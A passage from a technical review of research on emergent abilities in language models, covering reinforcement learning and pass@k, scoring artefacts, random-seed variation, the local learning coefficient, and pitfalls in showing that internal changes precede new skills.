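Reasoning is more disputed. A model that solves many more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned new methods, or it may use old ones more consistently. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of at least one success rises from 1% at k = 1 to 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) at k = 256.

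In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve given enough attempts. The same pattern appeared in other models and on coding and visual problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

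The measure can also detect when training extends the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, and for five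 of six of the hardest AIME problems.

These samples are small, so the checks don't settle the question for mathematics. In coding, the base models also overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew, and this is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The limit on answer length can also mislead, because a base model that runs out of space before finishing looks as if it can't solve the problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Few gains met this condition.

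Other experiments tried to draw reasoning out of base models without further training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model performed almost as well as its trained counterpart when just the first two tokens of its response were fixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites related work in which a base model recovered most of the trained model's accuracy when researchers substituted the trained model's choices at a few uncertain points. The two-token result is stronger evidence that the base model already had the skill, because two opening tokens can carry very little of the solution, while the substituted choices may include its hardest steps.

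*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong at first and right after training. The original model solved each of the 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct, so the problems were never far beyond its ability. Longer training also produced a modest improvement in reasoning itself.

The best evidence for new skills comes from a model whose earlier training the researchers controlled. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model learned to rewrite strings of symbols according to known rules. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. The model already knew the individual steps, and during reinforcement learning it learned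 to combine them into longer procedures.

This doesn't contradict the results of Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if a model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Ordinary training therefore mostly improves what the model can already do occasionally. A curriculum that builds up to harder problems may make such problems solvable. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would extend that range.

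When reinforcement learning mainly draws out a skill the base model already has, evaluators can predict the gain by sampling many answers from the base model, without examining activations. Training can make the model reliably solve a problem that the base model solves in 1% of attempts. Sampling may take hundreds of attempts per problem and requires a dependable way to check the answers. It would also have missed the gain on the hardest rewriting problems, where 1,024 attempts showed no sign of the skill that training later produced.

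## The view that the jump comes from the way skill is scored

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. On their account, language models improve steadily as they get larger, and the improvement looks sudden because researchers gave no credit for partly correct answers or asked too few questions. Their claim concerns models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

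### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right | Chance that a 100-question test shows none |
|---|---|---|---|
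| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | Under 0.1% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at a steady rate, while the share of entirely correct answers barely changes at first and then rises steeply. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, the same as a model that had learned nothing.

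Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss per token, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. If a model with N parameters has a loss of (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants, it gets a token right with probability exp(−(c/N)^a). For an answer of n tokens, this gives roughly

accuracy = exp(−n(c/N)^a)

The formula's curve has no break at any model size, but for long answers it looks much like the published jumps. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that in real models they are not.

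Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, since only the model's top-ranked option counts. The Brier score is a continuous alternative. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives the right option, so any change in that probability changes the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model had above-chance accuracy.

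They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two of 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use those two metrics. They tested the idea more directly on Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Some jumps may also be due to chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations where one could appear.

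Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the errors shrank steadily as the networks got larger. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. This proves that scoring can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. They claim only that scoring explains some of the reported cases.

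### Measuring very low success rates

Users can't tell from the number of wrong tokens how often a model's answer will be right, which is a drawback of replacing the pass-or-fail score. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the original score but measured it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until a fixed number have passed, usually one or two, and divides that number by the total sampled. If the target is two and the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated pass rate is 0.005%. They gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts.

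Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had pass rates on the order of one in 100,000, and these rose consistently with size. On a programming test and two other tasks, the pass rate P followed

ln(−ln P) = ln c − a ln N

This is the same law that Schaeffer and colleagues used, rearranged into a straight line that researchers can extend to larger models. Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass the programming test 5.987% of the time. The actual figure was 5.990%.

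That was the best of four predictions. The others missed by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next one and still failed most of the time, so the test doesn't cover the steep part of the curve. The test does show that a score of zero can hide steady, measurable improvement.

Finer measurement didn't make every task predictable. On five of eight tasks that required learning an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, pass rates rose faster than the law predicts. Having to get several steps right can't explain this. If each step follows the law, the easy steps soon stop causing failures, and progress comes to depend mostly on the hardest step, so it should slow relative to the straight line.

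Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for a task and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A formula that assumes two circuits fitted the curves better, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, and they describe their check of the idea as superficial. If they are right, a curve fitted to small models could miss a circuit that becomes important only in larger models.

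### Leads that come from the scoring

The choice of score also affects which of two events seems to come first. Suppose per-token accuracy on the ten-token task rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 training steps, and a researcher dates each score by when it reaches 50%. Per-token accuracy reaches 50% at step 5,000 and exact match at step 9,330, so per-token accuracy appears to lead by 4,330 steps, although both scores come from the same outputs. If the researcher raises the threshold for per-token accuracy to 95%, it reaches that threshold at step 9,500 and seems to lag behind exact match.

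If a measure taken inside the network rises smoothly and the skill has an all-or-nothing score, the internal measure will also tend to seem to rise before the skill, even if nothing inside the network changed first. For example, in Billa's small transformers, the internal measure's lead over the skill depended heavily on whether the skill's onset was dated by accuracy or log-probability.

Boaz Barak's blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak groups the hidden progress in sparse parity and grokking with the smoother scores of Schaeffer and colleagues.

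The comparison only partly fits those two cases. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, each answer was a single number, so the network didn't have to get a long string of tokens right. The loss on unseen problems stayed high while the loss calculated from the five frequencies alone was already falling. Both losses are continuous, so an all-or-nothing score can't have created the gap between them. The loss also stayed flat in the parity experiments.

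### Whether a smoother score answers the question

Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is little use, even though it is close. Likewise, a model whose probability of answering correctly rises from one in a million to one in a thousand still can't do the task in any practical sense.

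This is a good reason to keep exact match as the definition of a skill, but it doesn't show that the skill's arrival was unpredictable. Wei accepts that a smooth score would matter a lot if it could predict exact match, but reports seeing no substantial evidence that one can. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence, though only for low pass rates. Finding a smooth score after a jump is also much easier than choosing the right one beforehand.

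Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that one reason for the difficulty is that a model's choice on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. If a question has two options, and the probability of the right one rises from 2% to 4% while that of the wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, the log-probability of the right answer improves but the model switches to the wrong answer.

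Researchers measured, across five model families, how closely each question's score tracked the computation used in training. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the score compared the right option with the wrong ones. It was no higher with the Brier score, and lower with accuracy. A continuous score can therefore remove a visible jump and still be a poor basis for forecasting. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that seemingly sudden skills become predictable only after the pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

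### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Some steep rises remain when the scoring changes. Wei points to a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve itself bends sharply at a certain model size. On other BIG-Bench tasks, several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as accuracy did.

Baherwani and colleagues found that, during the training of Pythia models, the probability of the right next token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous score, but it can look flat while its logarithm climbs, so this result alone doesn't rule out earlier gradual progress.

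Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with artificial data are harder to explain by scoring. They trained four-layer transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With short rows, the ordinary loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they pushed the attention heads towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. The score was the same throughout, so it can't explain why some curves were smooth and others abrupt. The runs differed in how hard it was to learn where to attend.

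The scoring view also does little to explain structure that itself forms abruptly. Olsson and colleagues measured attention directly, without scoring answers as right or wrong, and saw induction heads develop within a short stretch of training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures of language, including word length and vocabulary. Because these measures are related, they would tend to change together anyway, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be.

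Averaging can have the opposite effect and make many sudden changes look like one smooth curve. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high, fell over a limited part of training and then levelled off. Many of these falls came early and progressively fewer came later, and together they reproduced the smooth decline of the average loss. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen period, the average loss fell 11% faster.

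*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting the loss both by example and by direction of movement through the weights. A smooth average loss is therefore poor evidence that a particular skill develops smoothly, and the scoring view depends on a smooth curve for that skill.

### Variation between random seeds

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, which can create another misleading jump. Suppose the chance that a training run acquires a skill is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% at four successive sizes. With one run at each size, the models will fail up to some size and succeed at every larger one about 71% of the time, even though the chance of success rises gradually.

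Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on longer ones. They trained models of each size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could do the task and those that mostly could not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. No run succeeded below a minimum size, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

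A better metric doesn't remove this kind of jump, because each model has either learned the skill or failed to. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and still found two groups of models. In another experiment, on turning statements into questions, most six-layer networks learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100%, while some learned a simpler rule based on word order and scored 0%.

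Training large models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models and replaced the last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the models with 500 million parameters split into one group near 0% accuracy and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss showed the same split. The models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached about 25% or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

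Seeds also affect when a skill appears during training, as Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia. Wang and colleagues, however, found that three separate runs learned individual tokens at similar times. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues used text from the same sources as the training data, while Baherwani and colleagues tested specific skills. Zhao and colleagues found that the pretraining loss of their 80 runs formed a single group even when the MMLU results did not. A developer who trains one large model therefore can't tell from its pretraining loss, or from a failed test, whether models of that size lack a skill or that run had an unlucky seed.

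## The view that structure and behaviour change together

A network's structure and behaviour can be expected to change at the same time, because training strengthens structures that lower the loss. A growing structure should therefore already be improving the outputs. Structure seems to change first only if the improvement is too small to notice, as in the two-weight network, or if something else hides it, as memorised answers do in grokking.

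Much of the evidence for this view comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers can estimate the theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), at any checkpoint without knowing how the network does its task.

### Why solutions with the same loss can differ

Two solutions can have the same loss and still differ in how precisely their weights have to be set. Suppose x and y measure how far two weights have moved from a solution with zero loss. If the loss nearby is x² + y², the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε. If the loss is x² alone, y makes no difference, and those settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by a factor of only 10.

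The LLC, written λ, is the exponent in this relationship. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant (some solutions add a logarithmic factor). The disc has an LLC of 1 and the strip an LLC of ½. The two-weight network also has an LLC of ½ once trained, because its perfect solutions lie along the curve ab = 1 and moving along that curve costs nothing. A lower LLC therefore means a simpler solution, in the sense that its weights need less precise specification.

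Singular learning theory also describes which solution is preferable given n examples. A Bayesian statistician would favour the region with the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ ln n

Between two solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower LLC. It favours a more complex solution only if that solution has a lower loss and there is enough data. For example, a solution with a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 30 replaces one with a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 10 as the favoured solution at about 20,000 examples, and the switch can be abrupt. But the theory describes changes as the number of examples grows, not the number of training steps, and ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference. The theory gives a reason to look for stages in training, but it doesn't predict when they will occur.

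Nobody can measure V directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start from the checkpoint's weights and take many small training steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the weights near their starting point. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the loss is x², the sampled values of x have a variance of about 1/(2nβ). That is also their average loss, so the formula gives ½, as it should. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is seldom at one, so the trend in the estimates is more trustworthy than their exact values.

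### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through training in two models. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. The other was a regression model with about 50,000 parameters. Each of its inputs listed pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict y for a new x. They smoothed each LLC curve, placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, and looked for other changes between the boundaries. The table shows what they found in the language model.

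| Training steps | Internal structure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | None reported | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Information about position becomes important | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen | None reported |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form | In-context learning begins |
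| After 17,000 | None found | None found |

By about step 1,000, the regression model had learned the best prediction that ignores the context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the context. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero during this period, and the LLC fell. Both models went through similar stages when trained with other seeds.

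Since the LLC requires no prior knowledge of the task, these matches are good evidence that it responds to real changes in a network. They are weaker evidence that structure and behaviour change at the same time. Induction heads and in-context learning both appear in a stage that lasts 8,500 steps, so either could have come thousands of steps before the other.

Some finer measurements in the same study showed structure changing before behaviour. Previous-token heads began to strengthen a stage before in-context learning. Even earlier, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the activations. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. They knew which heads to examine because they already knew the finished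 circuit. In the same network, therefore, a general measure of complexity can change along with behaviour while a measure of one particular circuit changes earlier.

### The learning coefficient during grokking

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated the LLC while a two-layer network learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the problems. They used only the training problems for the estimate, yet the LLC, averaged over 100 seeds, followed a curve much like that of the loss on unseen problems. The LLC rose to a peak after the network had memorised its training problems, then fell while accuracy on unseen problems climbed. They interpret this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one.

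Billa cites this result as showing that the LLC tracks such transitions but doesn't predict them. Cullen and colleagues write only that it tracks the onset of generalisation, and they report that it peaked before accuracy jumped, so the two changes were not strictly simultaneous. But nobody has shown that the peak could have forecast the jump. Cullen and colleagues set no threshold for a warning, and an average over 100 seeds can obscure the order of events in a single run. Anyone with held-out problems could also have monitored the loss on them, which is much easier to compute.

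The fall in the LLC is an experimental finding that their formulas don't establish. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give an LLC of at most 27,136 for a memorising solution and at most 80,896 for a general one, so the limit is higher for the general solution, whereas the measured LLC is lower. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the one for memorising treats the first layer's weights as fixed, and the one for the general solution assumes that it fully uses every hidden unit.

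Higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak in the LLC. This fits the idea that a network spends less time memorising if it avoids the most complex solutions, but the learning rate could have affected the delay and the peak separately.

### Sudden and gradual changes in language models

In language models, the evidence for simultaneous change is less direct. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt shifts in word statistics in a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The shifts occurred when the model's output changed from fragments to coherent words, and the loss curves showed no break at that point. But all of these statistics describe the text the model produced, so the study shows several aspects of behaviour changing together, not what happened inside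 the network.

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) compared internal and external measures in three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The external measure was accuracy on tests such as the MMLU exam. The internal measure was how well the right answers to the exam questions predicted the model's activations. Both rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens of training. Exam accuracy had also risen earlier, between about 1 and 10 billion tokens, which the researchers attribute to the models learning to follow the instructions.

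The study had only 18 to 28 checkpoints per model. Even with 28 checkpoints spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 300 billion tokens, the last two would be almost 60 billion tokens apart. One measure could therefore change much earlier in training than the other without the checkpoints showing it.

Some internal changes are also too gradual to have a clear date. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The probes had to tell apart paired sentences that differed in one or two words.

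| What distinguishes the sentences | Example | Onset | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | Step 1,000 | Abrupt |
| Positive or negative tone | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | Step 2,000 | Abrupt |
| Moral meaning that depends on several words | Lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | About step 5,000 | Gradual |
| Grammatical errors | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | Step 6,000 | Gradual |

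Distinctions that a single word can settle appeared abruptly, while those that depend on how words combine developed gradually. However, any change that takes less than 1,000 steps would look abrupt with measurements this far apart. The experiment also measured only what probes could detect, not what the model could do. When a representation develops over thousands of steps, any claim that it changes at the same time as behaviour again depends on where researchers place the onset.

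### Structure that develops after the skill appears

Structure can also keep changing after the behaviour has settled. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the circuit was still improving while weight decay removed the memorised solution. Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC kept falling after accuracy had levelled off on both training and unseen problems, so the solution was still getting simpler by that measure. The average curvature of the loss, which had followed the LLC until then, began to rise, meaning that the solution was also getting sharper.

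*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found something similar in a larger model, a Pythia model with a billion parameters. It compared checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, using a crosscoder, which finds a common set of features in the activations of several checkpoints. Early features responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off.

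The most detailed example concerns the nested structure of sentences. In "red apples are delicious", a network that builds meaning as a tree would first combine "red" with "apples", and its representation of that phrase would not depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured this by comparing each phrase's representation in the full sentence with its representation when the network could not attend to anything outside the phrase. They then searched for the division into nested phrases that made these differences smallest. The more this division improves on random ones, the more tree-like the network is scored.

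Seven of the eight networks tested became gradually more tree-like during training. A probe trained to recover sentence structure did not detect much of this change. On one dataset, the probe's score hardly changed after step 4,000 of 100,000, although the trees found by the new method kept getting closer to the correct grammar. A researcher who relied on the probe would have concluded that the structure had finished forming very early.

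In a follow-up, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained networks on tasks such as turning statements into questions. To turn "The dog that has eaten can sleep" into a question, the network has to move the main auxiliary verb, "can", to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb, "has". The training sentences fitted both rules, so only sentences of a new type could show which one a network had learned.

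Accuracy on the familiar type of sentence levelled off early, but the networks went on becoming more tree-like, so on this ordinary test behaviour came before structure. Accuracy on the new type, however, kept rising with longer training, from an average of under 40% at the point where earlier researchers would have stopped to roughly 80 to 90%. Murty and colleagues conclude that this later gain coincided with the growth of tree-like structure. Whether structure lags behind behaviour or changes with it can therefore depend on the test used.

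Networks of every depth became more tree-like, but the shallowest and deepest ones seldom or never learned the correct rule, so becoming more tree-like didn't guarantee the later gain. The networks that became the most tree-like generalised best.

In all of these cases, an early version of the structure could still have formed before the behaviour changed, as one did in the modular addition network before test scores rose.

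### What simultaneous change can hide

One reply from those who think structure comes first is that researchers may have studied tasks that were too easy, like those on which Billa found no gap. The induction circuit may be a similar case, because language models form it near the start of training, when much else is changing too.

Another reply is that checkpoints may be too far apart to show which change came first. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* suggests that more frequent checkpoints of its Pythia model might separate induction from heavy attention to the first token. Changes that appear at the same checkpoint therefore aren't necessarily simultaneous, but this doesn't show that structure came first. More frequent checkpoints could equally show that behaviour did.

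The strongest reply to the LLC results is that one number for a whole network can average out changes in its parts. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tested this by estimating a separate LLC for each attention head in the small language model described above, letting the sampling change only that head's weights. The heads' LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. When the heads were grouped by curve shape alone, the groups matched what the heads did, such as attending to the previous token, continuing repeated sequences or memorising common phrases.

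They also estimated how much information each head held about simple patterns that a one-layer model can predict. While the previous-token heads were strengthening, this estimate began to fall for the first layer's phrase-memorising heads and rise for second-layer heads. These opposite changes would partly cancel in a single number for the whole network. The two induction heads also began to perform in-context learning at different times. Separate estimates therefore show the order in which parts of the network changed, which the overall LLC doesn't show. However, the study didn't test whether any head's LLC changed before the skill it supports. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown, although Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly.

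The choice of checkpoints can change what a measure appears to find. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used a crosscoder on the weights that turn a Pythia model's activations into a score for each token. When the analysis included checkpoints from near the start of training, 24.1% of the features seemed to peak early and then fade. When the analysis of the same model began at step 256, only 0.02% did.

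## What it takes to show that the internal change came first

The apparent order of two changes in a network can depend on which checkpoints researchers examine, which internal quantity they track and how large a change has to be before they count it. Any of these choices can make the internal change seem to come first when it didn't, or hide the fact that it did.

### Thresholds

In the two-weight network, the product s can stand for both the structure and the skill. Neither can then come first, because they are the same variable. But if the skill's onset is defined as when s reaches 50%, the structure can appear to form earlier or later than the skill, depending on the threshold chosen for structure.

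| Threshold for structure | Structure's onset | Skill's onset (50%) | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 6.91 | Structure leads by 2.30 |
| 50% | 6.91 | 6.91 | Simultaneous |
| 90% | 8.01 | 6.91 | Structure lags by 1.10 |

Published thresholds can be even more unequal. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates its internal signal from the step where the signal exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed floor. It dates grokking from the step where accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations. Applying the tenfold and 98% thresholds to s gives onsets of 1.15 and 8.85, so s seems to lead itself by 87% of the time it takes to reach the 98% threshold. The paper's signal may still come first, but a long lead is weak evidence of that when the thresholds are this unequal.

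The same effect appears in real transformers. In Billa's network with 85 million parameters, the early collapse in RankMe rarely or never came first when a skill's onset was defined as half or less of the eventual improvement in log-probability. The collapse came first in 78% of cases when the threshold was 75% of that improvement, and in all cases when it was 90%. Billa prefers the higher thresholds because the network could hardly do the tasks at the lower ones. That is a good reason to use them for judging whether a skill is usable, but not for judging what changed first.

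One remedy is to use the same threshold for both curves, such as half of each curve's range, and to report whether the order holds at other thresholds. But a single odd measurement can distort the range. Howe twice had to replace a rule based on half of each run's maximum with fixed values, once because of an outlier late in the training of a Pythia model.

Comparing runs avoids the need for thresholds. If several runs have the same score at some step but differ in the internal measure, researchers can check whether the runs with more structure gain the skill sooner. The two-weight network cannot pass this test, because runs with the same loss always have the same s. The score has to be fine-grained, because runs that all have 0% accuracy could still differ in s, and s would then seem to add information that the loss already contained.

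### Checkpoints, smoothing and logarithmic axes

If researchers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a change they first see at step 5,000 could have happened any time after step 4,000. Two changes that first appear at the same checkpoint have no known order. If the skill appears one checkpoint after the structure, the structure came first, but the lead could be anywhere from one step to almost 2,000. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), 16 of 24 alarms came at the same checkpoint as the misalignment, four came earlier and four came later.

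Checkpoint spacing can reverse the apparent order if the two measures use different checkpoints. Suppose a structure forms at step 4,100 and the skill at step 4,250. If researchers test the skill every 100 steps but run a compute-heavy internal measure only every 1,000, they will date the skill to step 4,300 and the structure to step 5,000. Billa computed RankMe at 206 checkpoints in the two smallest networks but at only 76 in the next larger one, and notes that coarser sampling can move the apparent minimum by a few hundred steps.

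Smoothing can make a change appear before it happens. Suppose an internal measure jumps from 0 to 1 at step 10,000, and a researcher replaces each value with the average over the 1,000 steps on either side. The smoothed curve passes 10% at step 9,200, because the average there already includes values from after the jump. If the skill jumps at the same moment and the researcher doesn't smooth its curve, the measure seems to change 800 steps before the skill. Nobody could get this warning during a live run, because the later values wouldn't exist yet. Averaging only over earlier steps avoids the false lead but makes the change appear slightly late, so both curves need to be smoothed the same way.

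On a logarithmic time axis, late events can look simultaneous when they are thousands of steps apart. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 143,000, the gap between steps 1,000 and 6,000 takes up 15% of the width, while the equally long gap between steps 100,000 and 105,000 takes up 0.4%. A logarithmic vertical axis changes a curve's shape, and therefore changes any onset defined by that shape. In the two-weight network, s rises fastest at time 6.91, but log s rises fastest at the start.

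### Measures chosen after the jump

Researchers who already know when a skill appeared can search many internal measures for one that changed earlier, and they may find one by chance. Suppose they try 20 independent measures unrelated to the skill, each as likely to change before it as after. A particular measure has a 1 in 32 chance of changing first in all five runs with different seeds, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 47%. With ten seeds, that 47% falls to 2%. The safest remedy is to choose the measure on some runs and test it on new ones.

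Many studies have too few runs to show that the internal change came first. With three runs, even a single internal measure chosen beforehand would change before the capability in every run one time in eight by chance. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint, so it is usually unclear whether another seed would have produced the same circuit. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training ends, as AI companies already do for the loss.

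Some measures, such as RankMe, change early in every run whatever the task, so running more seeds won't show whether the change is related to the skill. Researchers can test for this by making the skill appear earlier in some runs and later in others, for example by changing the amount of training data. If the measure still changes at the same point in every run, it can't indicate when the skill will appear.

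But structure and skill can also move together because they share a cause. A lower learning rate slows all learning, so both arrive later whether or not one depends on the other. A scheduled drop in the learning rate could also trigger both changes, and the faster one would look like a precursor. In Howe's small language models, halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between a precursor and the skill. Howe didn't vary the learning rate schedule, so its effect remains untested.

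Barez and colleagues describe a design called the forked run, which can separate these causes. Researchers start several continuations from the same checkpoint and change one factor in each. If the structure and the skill appear on time even with a constant learning rate, the learning-rate schedule did not trigger them. In another continuation, researchers can hold back only the structure and see whether the skill still appears.

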